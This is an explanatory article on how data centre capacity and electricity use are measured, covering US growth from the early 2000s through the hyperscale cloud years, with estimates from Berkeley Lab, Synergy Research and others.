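# How fast data centres have been built since 2022, compared with the cloud era

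## What a data centre is and how its size and power are measured

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses the computers behind websites, company software and artificial intelligence (AI). The computers run day and night, use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, which the building has to remove. Companies have built data centres in two big waves. During the cloud era, roughly 2006 to 2022, growth came mainly from rented computing, software that businesses use over the internet, and consumer services such as search and video. Demand for AI drives the second wave, which followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The size of a data centre can be measured by its number of servers, its maximum power or the electricity it uses in a year, and how much faster the second wave has been depends a good deal on which measure is used.

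The core equipment in a data centre is servers (computers), storage devices and network equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025). Operators stack the servers in racks, which are cabinets about two metres tall, and line the racks up in rows. Ordinary servers run on central processing units, and AI servers add accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPU. The site also has cooling equipment, batteries that bridge a power cut, and backup generators, which usually burn diesel. According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% at an efficient site run by one of the largest operators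 to more than 30% at an inefficient corporate one.

AI has increased the amount of power a single rack can use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from a research group that tracks the AI industry, puts a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs at more than 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with a common 10 kW for racks without AI. For *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 800 owners and operators on behalf of the Uptime Institute, an industry research body. The most common rack density was still 4 to 5 kW, and about three-quarters of the facilities had no rack at 30 kW or above.

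Data centre owners fall into three groups. An enterprise data centre belongs to the company that uses it, and may be just a closet or a room in an office block. A colocation company builds space and power and leases them to others. A hyperscale operator, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta, runs very large data centres for its own services or for cloud customers, often with several buildings on one campus sharing a power supply. These categories are not sharply defined. The Congressional Research Service reports an industry rule that a hyperscale site has at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet and more than 100 megawatts of power, but 5,000 servers sharing 100 megawatts would have 20 kW each, far more than an ordinary server can use. Hyperscale operators also rent colocation space, so one building can fit two categories. Colocation and hyperscale sites held 74% of US servers in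 2023.

Cloud computing is a way of selling the computing done in data centres. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard definition, describes it as a shared pool of computing resources that customers use over a network, on demand, and that the provider can supply or withdraw quickly. In software as a service (SaaS), customers use the provider's finished application, such as web-based email, often through a web browser, and manage none of the underlying machinery. Other customers rent raw processing and storage and install their own software. When a firm replaces its own mail server with a SaaS product, the work moves from its office to another company's data centre, so some of the capacity built in the cloud era replaced older server rooms.

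### The power of a single site

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site with room for 100 MW of computers has at least four power figures, and a company could honestly quote any of the first three in a press release.

| Measure | What it covers | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | The most that servers, storage and network equipment can draw | 100 MW |
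| Facility power | IT power plus cooling and electrical losses at peak | 130 MW |
| Interconnection capacity | The most the site asks the grid to be able to supply | 150 MW |
| Average draw | A year's electricity use divided by the hours in the year | 75 MW |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | A year's total energy use divided by the energy the computing equipment used | 1.25 |
| Utilisation | Average draw as a share of a stated capacity | 50% of interconnection capacity |

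The increase from 100 MW of IT power to 130 MW of facility power uses the typical ratio of 1.3 given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for hyperscale operators and 1.4 for everyone else unless there is evidence of a different ratio, so a data centre with 100 MW of IT power could need 120 or 140 MW in total. A sample entry in Epoch AI's database lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4, for Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas that Oracle equips for OpenAI.

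That ratio is a peak PUE, which compares the two capacities, assuming that cooling has to cope with the hottest day. Ordinary PUE is averaged over a year and is a little lower, which is why the table uses 1.25. The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced the measure in 2007. Uptime found an average of 2.50 that year, meaning that for every unit of energy that reached a computer, another 1.5 units went on cooling and losses. The 2026 average is 1.52.

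The survey average of 1.52 is too high for a large new site because it gives a small, old server room the same weight as a giant campus. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.36 when facilities are weighted by capacity. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), gives a modelled figure of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024. Multiplying the example site's IT power by 1.52 would give 152 MW, 22 MW more than the site needs at its peak.

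Owners then request a grid connection larger than the peak, to leave a design margin. The 20 MW margin here is an assumption, but requesting extra capacity is normal. Data centres often start with an oversized grid connection and fill with servers gradually, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In Texas, the load of data centres that came into service between 2022 and 2024 was 49.8% of the amount they had requested, according to *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), a planning document from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator.

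Smith and colleagues also assume that about 50% of interconnection capacity is used. They attribute this to redundancy and maintenance, and say the figure is poorly documented. The agreement with the Texas data is encouraging but probably a little lucky, because ERCOT measured load for grid planning rather than energy use over a year, and the sites that opened in 2024 were presumably still filling up.

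Utilisation can be measured against different capacities, so the denominator should always be stated. The example site's average of 75 MW over the year is 50% of its interconnection capacity but 58% of its facility power. At a PUE of 1.25, the computers use 60 MW of that 75 MW, which is 60% of IT power. The Berkeley Lab study defines "utilization" differently, as how hard a server computes relative to its maximum. It assumes 80% for servers that train AI models and, by 2030, only 20% for servers that answer users' requests, because operators must own enough machines for the busiest hour and those machines sit partly idle for the rest of the day. In the study's model, an idle AI server still draws about a fifth of its rated power, so a server's average power does not fall in proportion to its workload.

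### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Megawatts and gigawatts measure power, the rate at which a site draws electricity or could draw it. Terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the total amount of electricity drawn over time. A constant load of 1 GW would use 8.76 TWh in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. Seattle uses around 9 TWh a year, or about 1 GW on average, according to Epoch AI.

The example site used 75 MW × 8,760 hours, or 0.66 TWh, over the year. At its full 130 MW all year, it would have used 1.14 TWh. Popular comparisons with households usually don't account for this difference. The Congressional Research Service equates 100 MW with 80,000 US homes, explicitly assuming that the supply runs continuously. At the same household use, the example site's average draw of 75 MW matches about 62,000 homes, and its facility power of 130 MW would match about 108,000.

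Converting energy back to capacity takes two steps, which Berkeley Lab's figures can illustrate. Its model estimates energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh) by multiplying the number of servers by the average power each one draws. Its central forecast for all US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh.

1. Divide by the hours in a year: 649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 74 GW of average draw, cooling included.
2. Divide by the assumed utilisation: 74 GW ÷ 0.5 ≈ 148 GW of interconnection capacity.

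The first step is arithmetic, so all the uncertainty comes from the second, which depends on the assumed utilisation. For the same servers, the answer would be about 123 GW at 60% utilisation and 185 GW at 40%. Smith (2025) warned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a talk on the laboratory's earlier estimates, that the capacity figures the industry often quotes do not relate directly to any value that converts into consumption.

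In one of the study's alternative scenarios, AI servers are used more heavily and idle at higher power than the central case assumes. US data centres would then use 782 TWh in 2030, a fifth more than in the central case. Interconnection capacity would stay at 148 GW because the equipment is the same, but its utilisation would rise to about 60%. Estimates that calculate energy use from capacity also depend on the utilisation they assume, and Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* cites this as a likely reason why published global totals disagree.

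Neither unit measures computing capacity, so Epoch AI converts a site's chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic (about 2 quadrillion operations a second per H100). The 206 MW at Abilene corresponds to roughly 255,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips do more calculations per unit of energy, so computing capacity can grow faster than power.

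### From announcement to running computers

A capacity figure also needs a date and the project's stage of development. A project counts as announced once its owner has published a plan or asked a utility for power, even if nothing has been built. In April 2026 ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, issued a demand forecast based partly on what utilities reported about their large customers, and cautioned that it "is not a prediction of what will be built". ERCOT's chief executive thought the forecast was too high.

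Permits are firmer evidence. US data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often shows how many buildings and how much backup power are planned. Plans can still change after the application. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch AI.

Satellites can photograph the start of construction, which should make it the easiest stage to date, but sources differ on whether clearing the land counts. Work can also be delayed after it starts, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. The site then needs power, from the grid or from on-site turbines, before the owner can fill the halls with computers, which also takes time. Buildings on one campus can be at different stages at once. Epoch AI's March 2026 entry for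 Abilene lists two buildings in operation, two that looked complete but were not fully running, a fifth with light construction work still under way, and a sixth without its chillers. Epoch AI judged that the second pair was not fully running partly from the number of cars parked outside.

The pipeline is capacity that has been announced but is not yet operating. Operating capacity can already run computers, whether or not the racks are full, so a new hall adds to operating capacity before it adds much to electricity use. The IEA estimates that a data centre can be operational in two to three years, so a surge in announcements should take about that long to show up in operating capacity, and some of the announced capacity will never operate.

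When a request for power rests on a letter from a company officer and not on a signed contract, ERCOT's planners count 55.4% of it, because only that share of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025. For data centres, they then multiply the result by 49.8%, the share of requested power that such sites had drawn. A 100 MW data centre request backed by an officer's letter therefore enters the plan as 27.6 MW.

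### Three meanings of pace

The speed of building can mean the number of sites opened in a year, the capacity added in a year, or the percentage by which total capacity grew. One of these can fall while another rises. If twenty 10 MW buildings open in one year and two 1 GW campuses open in the next, the number of sites opened falls by 90% while the capacity added rises tenfold.

Counting sites gives a 10 MW building the same weight as a 1 GW campus, which mattered less when most sites were of similar size. The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* gives 10 to 25 MW for a conventional data centre and 100 MW or more for a hyperscale one built for AI. The 99 AI sites that Epoch AI covered in 2026 had 15.7 GW of IT power in total, an average of about 159 MW. By the IEA's figures, matching that total would take roughly 600 to 1,600 conventional data centres. Ordinary facilities have been growing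 too. The Uptime Institute (2026) found that the share of surveyed facilities with at least 30 MW of IT capacity doubled from 12% to 24% in three years. Counts also vary because some analysts include only whole-building data centres and leave out server rooms.

Capacity added per year avoids this problem, provided that the figures for both years use the same measure and count projects at the same stage. Comparing a later year's announced interconnection capacity with an earlier year's operating IT power would exaggerate growth.

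Percentage growth depends heavily on the starting point. Adding 10 GW to 40 GW is growth of 25%, while adding it to 100 GW is growth of 10%. A young industry can therefore grow by a high percentage with modest construction. Smith and colleagues forecast that the United States will add 17.4 GW of interconnection capacity a year from 2024 to 2030, or 22% a year. If growth were a steady 22% a year, the country would add about 10 GW in the first year and 27 GW in the last.

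## Server rooms and the first cloud campuses, 2000 to 2014

In the early 2000s most American servers sat in small rooms inside ordinary commercial buildings. The *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that the country had 5.6 million servers in 2000 and 11 million in 2006. Nearly all were volume servers, meaning machines that cost less than $25,000. In 2005, 37% of volume servers were in closets of under 200 square feet or server rooms of under 500, and another 17% were in rooms of under 1,000. Only 30% were in enterprise-class data centres, the industry's term for sites of at least 5,000 square feet.

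Those shares come from one year of data from one market-research firm, IDC. Smith and colleagues also used IDC data in Berkeley Lab's 2016 report on US data centres, and estimated that about half of all servers were in closets and server rooms.

Firms often gave each application its own machine, which wasted a lot of power. A volume server typically used 5 to 15% of its computing capacity while drawing 60 to 90% of its maximum power. Brown and colleagues assumed that data centres drew, on average, twice as much power as their computing equipment (a PUE of 2.0), based on measurements at 22 sites, most of them on the West Coast. The largest data centres of the time had peak loads of tens of megawatts.

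### The 1999 forecast

Alarm about computers' electricity use predates the cloud campuses. On 31 May 1999 *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber, a *Forbes* columnist, and Mark Mills. They estimated that the internet accounted for 8% of US electricity demand, or 13% with all other computers and chips included, and thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade.

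Huber and Mills started with the desktop PC. They assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts and that the average user spent 12 hours a week online, and said this implied about 1,000 kWh a year. Those figures give 624 kWh, though Huber and Mills thought business use was higher than the 12 hours, which mostly reflected home use. They then counted at least 100 million devices on the internet, including servers and routers, and arrived at 290 TWh a year. That is an average of 2,900 kWh per device, or about 330 watts running day and night.

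Specialists first objected to the article's wattage figure for PCs. The letters and emails that followed appear in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. Two Berkeley Lab researchers, writing with an industry association and an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), replied that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts. An office PC, monitor and printer together drew about 60 watts on average over the year. They added that the article had counted twice as many PCs in businesses as there were.

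Mills answered that a government survey had already attributed 4% of the national electricity supply in 1995 to computers in commercial buildings, and that his own model gave a compatible 6% for all computers that year. Amory Lovins, who ran the research group Rocky Mountain Institute, pointed out that the total depended on what was counted, since a loose enough definition of digital energy use could include most of the commercial sector. He also noted that a coal-industry group had sponsored the work and that Mills was the group's science adviser. Lovins had a position of his own, as he had promoted efficient office equipment since 1990, but the dispute over how much power computers used did not depend on anyone's motives.

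Jonathan Koomey, then a staff scientist at Berkeley Lab, became the best-known critic of the claim. He and his colleagues spent the next few years producing better estimates of how much electricity office and network equipment used. In *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, Koomey (2011) called the *Forbes* claims "erroneous in every important respect".

His national totals allow a rough test of the forecast. Half of US electricity use in 2010 was about 1,940 TWh. To reach that from the 13% that Huber and Mills claimed, computers' use would have had to grow by about 1,500 TWh, but total US use rose by only 463 TWh between 2000 and 2010. Everything else that runs on electricity would have had to use about a third less. Data centres, the fastest-growing part of the digital economy's demand, used about 2% of US electricity in 2010.

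### Google at The Dalles

Meanwhile, the largest internet companies were starting to build their own data centres. Google opened the first data centre that it both owned and operated at The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006, according to Google's *The Dalles, Oregon*. Markoff and Hansell (2006), reporting from the town for the *New York Times* that June, described a computing centre as big as two football fields, with twin cooling plants four storeys high. The area had good network connections and cheap hydroelectric power from the Columbia River. The site is across the street from a former aluminium plant, which had also been located there for the cheap power.

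The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Google The Dalles Data Center, Oregon* puts the cost at around $600 million. Google later put its total investment there at $1.8 billion, and it now reports more than $7 billion for Oregon as a whole, so any cost given for a campus needs a date. During construction the city dealt with a company called Design LLC. A local official told Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, that the city had approved three buildings and that work on two was nearly finished. Secrecy continued after the opening, when local newspaper editors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before Google let them in, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Inside Google's Oregon Data Center* (2007).

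Google did not say how much power the site used, so outsiders estimated it. The best-known estimate, 103 MW, came from *Harper's Magazine*. Slashdot's *Google's Addiction to Cheap Electricity* gives the calculation as three buildings of 68,680 square feet each, multiplied by a projected industry standard of 500 watts per square foot. Only two of the buildings existed at the time, and the same calculation for those two gives 69 MW.

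The figure of 500 watts per square foot also looks far too high. Brown and colleagues cited a survey of more than 20 data centres in which computing equipment drew between 10 and almost 100 watts per square foot. Doubling the top of that range to allow for cooling gives 200 watts, or 41 MW for all three buildings. Google also told Koomey in 2011 that its data centres worldwide used less than 1% of the global total, which he then put at 198.8 TWh. That is an average of less than 227 MW for the whole company, and one Oregon site is unlikely to have used nearly half of it. The Dalles probably drew tens of megawatts in its first years. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated the AI data centre there at 154 MW of IT power.

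Microsoft also built in the Columbia corridor. By 2011 Facebook had published efficiency data for its site at Prineville, Oregon, and some cloud facilities had a PUE below 1.1, about half the 2.0 of an ordinary server room. Google, Amazon and Facebook also bought servers directly from the factories that made them instead of from the big computer brands, or assembled their own.

That last habit made servers harder to count. IDC tracked sales by the established brands, so Google's machines were missing from the data behind the national estimates. Koomey estimated, by "educated guesswork", that Google had 350,000 servers in 2005 and 900,000 in 2010, the latter equal to 2.8% of the world's volume servers. Smith and colleagues had no count of servers in hyperscale sites either. They assumed that these sites' share of American servers rose in a straight line from zero in 2005 to 40% in 2020, which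 puts it at 24% in 2014, eight years after The Dalles opened.

### The 2007 report to Congress and what happened

The *Forbes* forecast was wrong, but data centres were using more electricity each year. Congress asked the EPA for a study, and the agency convened a team led by Berkeley Lab (Brown and colleagues). They multiplied the number of servers, disk drives and network ports in the country by the electricity each one used, then doubled the result to account for cooling and electrical losses. They estimated that US data centres used 28.2 TWh in 2000 and 61.4 TWh in 2006, or 1.5% of national electricity use that year.

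The team then projected electricity use in 2011 under five scenarios. If the growth of 2000 to 2006 continued, use would reach 124.5 TWh. If the efficiency improvements already under way also continued, it would reach 107.4 TWh. The other three scenarios assumed increasing effort to save energy, and the most ambitious ended at 33.6 TWh, just over half the 2006 level. The press and policymakers focused on the warning that use could nearly double in five years. The report also gave a peak load of 7 GW, rising to 12 GW by 2011, but these figures are average draw, since 61.4 TWh spread evenly over a year is 7 GW.

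Koomey revisited the question in 2011 at the request of the *New York Times*. He worked from IDC's newer server counts, without metering any data centres, and gave a range to reflect the uncertainty. His upper case for 2010 assumed that power use per server had kept rising as it did from 2000 to 2005, and his lower case assumed it had stayed flat. The US range was 67.1 to 85.6 TWh, with a midpoint 36% above 2005, after a doubling in the previous five years. The worldwide midpoint was 56% above 2005. Datamation's *Data Centers Use Less Power Than Expected* (2011), a digest of the newspaper's story, gave the 56% as the US figure, which made the American slowdown look smaller than it was.

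Smith and colleagues extended the series in 2016, estimating that US data centres used 70 TWh of electricity in 2014. They estimated that use grew by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and about 4% from 2010 to 2014. The table gives the three studies' estimates in TWh. In the last column, the figures for 2010 and earlier are calculated backwards from 70 TWh using those growth rates.

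| Year | 2007 report to Congress | 2011 study | 2016 Berkeley Lab report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 28.2 | 28.2 | about 29 |
| 2005 | – | 56.0 | about 54 |
| 2006 | 61.4 | – | – |
| 2010 | 95.5 (projected) | 67.1 to 85.6 | about 67 |
| 2011 | 107.4 (projected) | – | – |
| 2014 | – | – | 70 |

The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three studies relied on IDC's server data and Koomey worked on all of them. Later estimates were also lower. In Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, Smith and her co-authors put use at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 10 TWh below the earlier estimate for 2014. In *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, Koomey puts worldwide use in 2010 at 194 TWh, below his earlier range of 203 to 272 TWh.

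Data centres used between 60 and 70 TWh in 2011, depending on the Berkeley Lab report, so the 107.4 TWh projection was 50 to 80% too high. It was still much better than the *Forbes* article, because it started from a sound figure for use at the time and was presented as approximate, whereas Huber and Mills started from a figure for a desktop PC's power use that was several times too high.

### Why growth slowed

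The projection for 2011 was too high mainly because companies installed fewer servers than IDC had forecast. IDC expected the United States to have 15.4 million volume servers in 2010, but Koomey's adjusted count was 11.5 million. One efficiency scenario in the 2007 report, which assumed better management of existing equipment, projected 76.4 TWh for 2010, the same as the midpoint of Koomey's range. Koomey called the match a coincidence. The scenario assumed that operators would run their servers more efficiently, but the lower electricity use came mostly from their having fewer servers.

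The recession explains part of the shortfall. Server shipments dropped sharply in 2009, and the *New York Times* attributed the slowdown "mostly" to the recession. Koomey's figures also support a large role for it. When he replaced IDC's old server forecast with the newer counts and changed little else, growth from 2005 to 2010 fell from 93% to 53% in the United States but only from 98% to 78% worldwide. Virtualisation was available in every country, so the larger American shortfall probably reflects the financial crisis.

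The recession cannot fully explain the slowdown, because growth in the number of servers had already begun to slow by early 2007 and did not recover afterwards. Smith and colleagues found that server shipments grew 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, 5% a year from 2005 to 2010 and 3% a year after that.

Virtualisation is the better explanation for the years after 2010. It lets one physical server run several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. This saves a lot of electricity because an idle server of that time drew about two-thirds of its maximum power. Five servers with a maximum of 330 watts, each 10% busy, draw about 232 watts each, or 1,160 watts in total. If one machine takes over all five workloads, and the software that manages them adds 5 percentage points, that machine is 55% busy and draws about 281 watts. The same work takes about a quarter of the electricity,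 and the cooling load falls too. The US Postal Service had already found that it could do without 791 of its 895 physical servers.

Brown and colleagues gave virtualisation little weight in the 107.4 TWh projection, assuming that by 2011 it would let 100 servers do the work of at most 108. In their most ambitious scenario, one server replaced five everywhere except in server closets.

Cooling improved more slowly. Koomey used an average PUE of 1.83 to 1.92 for 2010, against 2.0 five years earlier, which cuts total electricity use by 4 to 8%. Moving servers to more efficient sites saved more. Smith and colleagues put the 2014 PUE at 2.5 for a server room and 1.2 for a hyperscale site. They also assumed that servers were about 45% busy at hyperscale sites and 10% busy in a company's own facilities, and calculated that one hyperscale server could replace 3.75 servers elsewhere. They estimated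 that if efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level, US data centres would have used about 112 TWh in 2014, 60% more than they did.

The estimate's accuracy depends on its assumptions about how busy the servers were, and few measurements of that existed. Koomey also warned that in many data centres 10 to 30% of machines were running without doing useful work, and that the server counts probably missed many of them.

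### How many megawatts a year?

Nobody kept a public count of data centres opening and closing in these years, so the megawatts built each year are unknown. Electricity estimates give the net change in average power draw. By Koomey's figures, it rose from 3.2 GW in 2000 to 6.4 GW in 2005, or about 640 MW a year. From 2005 to 2010 it rose by between 260 and 680 MW a year. Smith and colleagues found that it grew 4% in total from 2010 to 2014, or about 80 MW a year.

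Berkeley Lab assumes 50% utilisation when it converts its forecasts for 2028 and 2030 into capacity. At that rate, capacity is twice average draw, so data centres would have added about 1.3 GW of interconnection capacity a year in the early 2000s and about 0.15 GW a year in the early 2010s. There is little evidence that 50% was right for a period when many server rooms were half-empty, so these capacity figures are rougher than those for average draw.

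A more serious problem is that these are net figures. If a firm closes a server room that drew 2 MW and moves the work to a campus where it needs 1 MW, the national total falls by 1 MW even though a builder has added 1 MW. The federal government alone closed about 1.7 million square feet of data centre space after 2010, which Smith and colleagues equate to roughly 60,000 servers.

Their assumptions allow a rough estimate of the construction that the net figure hides. If the hyperscale share of about 13 million servers rose from 13% in 2010 to 24% in 2014, hyperscale sites gained about 350,000 servers a year. At about 260 watts each and a PUE of 1.2, those servers would have added around 110 MW of average draw a year, more than the country's net increase. The estimate relies on the assumption that the hyperscale share rose in a straight line to 40%, and it leaves out new colocation space.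 Construction in the early 2010s was therefore probably well above what the flat electricity totals suggest, and this gap persisted for a few years after 2014.

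## The hyperscale cloud years, 2015 to 2022

US data centres used about as much electricity in 2016 as in 2014, even though the big cloud and internet companies kept opening new sites. Electricity use started to climb in 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out. No government agency counted the buildings, so most accounts of how many there were rely on a worldwide tally of hyperscale sites by Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm. The main source on US electricity use is Berkeley Lab, whose model starts from server sales, so it doesn't require a building count.

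### Synergy's count

Synergy Research Group picks about 20 of the largest cloud and internet firms, including the leading sellers of SaaS and rented computing, and lists the data centres each one uses. According to its *Pipeline of Over 300 New Hyperscale Data Centers Drives Healthy Growth Forecasts* (2022), all the firms meet Synergy's definition of hyperscale, but the release gives no minimum size for a site. The trade magazine BD+C explained the 2017 total using the industry's 5,000-server rule, which Synergy may not apply.

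Some new sites on the list are probably halls that a cloud company rents in an existing building. Synergy Research Group's *Microsoft, Amazon and Google Account for Over Half of Today’s 600 Hyperscale* (2021) estimates that more than 70% of hyperscale data centres are in leased facilities or belong to the operators' partners. A company can also add a lot of capacity to an existing campus without changing the count.

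| Date | Operating sites, worldwide | Known pipeline | Firms tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | just over 390 | at least 69 | 24 |
| End of 2018 | 430 | 132 | 20 |
| Autumn 2019 | 504 | – | – |
| Mid-2020 | 541 | 176 | 20 |
| End of 2020 | 597 | 219 | 20 |
| Mid-2021 | 659 | – | 19 |
| Autumn 2021 | 700 | – | 19 |
| End of 2021 | 728 | 314 | 19 |

The end-2018 row comes from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Jumps to 430* (2019). The figure of 504 comes from *Synergy Research Group* (2019), a blog post from the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, and the figure of 728 comes from Computer Weekly.

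Synergy also publishes the number of sites that opened, which can be compared with these totals. It reported 111 openings across 2019 and 2020, which Sverdlik (2021), in *Synergy Says Number of Hyperscale Data Centers Doubled Since 2015*, splits into 59 in 2019 and 52 in 2020. Over the same two years the published total rose by 167, from 430 to 597. That is 56 more than the number of openings, and a few older sites closed in 2020, so at least 56 sites were added to the list without having opened in those years.

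More than half of the discrepancy appeared in the second half of 2020. According to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Reaches 541 in Mid-2020* (2020), 26 sites opened in the first half of that year. That leaves 26 for the second half, but the total rose by 56, a difference of 30. The other 26 unexplained sites appeared between the end of 2018 and mid-2020.

The most likely explanation is that Synergy kept finding sites that had opened earlier and added them to its history without reissuing the old totals. Its later releases support this. *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* gives a total of 1,297 and describes it as nearly triple the number in early 2018. That implies more than 432 sites in early 2018, but the figure Synergy published at the time was just over 390.

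Changes in the list of firms could also have contributed. BD+C reported that the 2017 total covered 24 firms, and Synergy tracked 20 a year later. The number stayed at 20 through 2019 and 2020, though one firm could have replaced another. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, may account for some of the rise in 2021. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Grows to 659* (2021) says it came "from almost nowhere" to rank seventh in data-centre spending. The total had risen by 62 in six months, about twice the 32 implied by the release's average of 16 openings a quarter.

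Subtracting the openings reported for 2019 and 2020 from the 597 sites at the end of 2020 gives about 486 at the end of 2018, plus the few that later closed. That implies growth of about 11% a year, compared with 18% in the published totals. Openings are the better guide to the pace of building, and they fell slightly in the first year of the pandemic. The rise of 131 sites in 2021 probably also includes some older ones.

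Synergy's public releases give growth rates and shares for capacity, but no megawatts. By autumn 2021 the number of sites had doubled in five years and their capacity in less than four, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Capacity Doubles in Under Four Years* (2021). That is about 15% a year for sites and at least 19% for capacity, so the average site's capacity was growing by 3 or 4% a year. Operator-owned sites were generally much bigger than leased ones. In early 2022 the United States had almost 40% of the sites and half of the capacity, so the average American site was about one and a half times as large as the average site elsewhere.

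The pipeline grew from 31% of the operating total at the end of 2018 to 43% in early 2022. Bisnow's *Record Demand Means Even More Data Center Development Lies Ahead* described the 314 pipeline sites as "currently being built", but Synergy's pipeline also includes sites at the planning stage.

### Berkeley Lab's method

Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, by Arman Shehabi, Smith and eight others, uses a bottom-up model that calculates a national total from individual machines in five steps.

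1. Take the number of servers shipped to US customers each year, from IDC. Shipments ran at 2.8 to 3.4 million a year from the mid-2000s to 2016, then grew steadily and passed 6.5 million in 2022.
2. Add up the shipments over an average server's lifetime to get the installed base, meaning all the servers in use. The model assumes a lifetime of 4.4 years until 2019, 5 years in 2020 and 5.7 years by 2023. The installed base was 14 million in 2014 and 21 million at the end of 2020.
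3. Estimate the average power of each type of server, which is its idle power plus its utilisation multiplied by the difference between maximum and idle power.
4. Multiply the installed base by average power and by 8,760 hours. Do the same for storage drives and network equipment.
5. Multiply the result by PUE to include cooling and electrical losses. The national average in the model fell from 1.6 in 2014 to 1.4 in 2023.

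In 2014, a server with two processors drew at most 365 watts, and 51% of that, or 186 watts, when idle. Servers in companies' own data centres were 11% busy on average, so each drew 186 watts plus 11% of the remaining 179 watts, or about 206 watts. The same machine at a hyperscale site was 45% busy and drew about 267 watts.

The country's 14 million servers used about 30 TWh in 2014, or about 245 watts each. Storage used another 7 TWh and networks a little under 2. Multiplying the sum by 1.6 gives about 62 TWh. Berkeley Lab's total is 58 TWh, and rounding probably accounts for most of the difference.

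Several inputs are judgements. Industry analysts told the team that a typical two-processor server sold in 2023 could draw 1,000 watts or more, and a benchmark database suggested about 750. The team chose 600 watts, the average in another database whose servers were closer to those companies were buying. The PUE figures come from more than a million simulations of cooling systems in the weather of 965 places. The simulations assume that the equipment works as designed, which the team concedes "is rarely the case", so this assumption probably makes the estimate of energy use somewhat too low.

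The lifetime assumption affects growth most directly. Extending a server's life from 4.4 to 5.7 years would raise the installed base by 30% if shipments stayed constant, and by somewhat less if they were growing. Some of the increase after 2019 therefore comes from assuming that companies kept old machines longer. If they did, the electricity use is real, and new servers needed extra space because the old ones still filled their racks.

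### Electricity use from 2014 to 2022

Berkeley Lab estimates that US data centres used 58 TWh of electricity in 2014, about 60 TWh in 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. By its estimates, use grew by an average of about 7% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2023.

The 7% average combines two flat years followed by two years of about 12% growth, so the acceleration began in 2017. The combined average power draw of US data centres rose by about 0.9 GW a year in 2017 and 2018, more than the 0.64 GW a year of the early 2000s. From 2018 to 2023 it rose by about 2.3 GW a year.

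The report attributes the turn in 2017 to a growing installed base and to the arrival of AI servers in significant numbers. Judging by its own figures, though, ordinary servers probably accounted for most of the 16 TWh rise between 2016 and 2018. AI servers with GPUs used less than 2 TWh in 2017, and GPU shipments to US data centres stayed at about half a million a year or fewer until 2019. Those shipments began to grow rapidly in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

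Berkeley Lab's 2016 report did not predict this change. Its main scenario showed electricity use staying flat until 2020, but the 2024 estimates for 2018 to 2020 are higher than those in any of the 2016 scenarios. Shehabi and his co-authors say the earlier scenarios did not account for the rise of AI, but the scenarios must also have missed much of the growth in ordinary servers.

If electricity use had grown at a steady 18% a year from 2018, it would have reached about 149 TWh in 2022. The actual figure was probably lower, because growth was speeding up and more of the increase would have come in 2023. In 2026, Smith and colleagues also revised the recent estimates slightly downwards, implying 168 TWh for 2023. A range of 130 to 150 TWh for 2022 seems reasonable, or an average draw of 15 to 17 GW.

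### How the move to the cloud hid construction

Data centre electricity use was nearly flat worldwide, as it was in the United States. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, *Science*, 2020) applied a bottom-up model to the whole world. According to a summary by Koomey, a co-author, data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level, storage capacity rose 26-fold, and internet traffic to and from data centres rose 11-fold.

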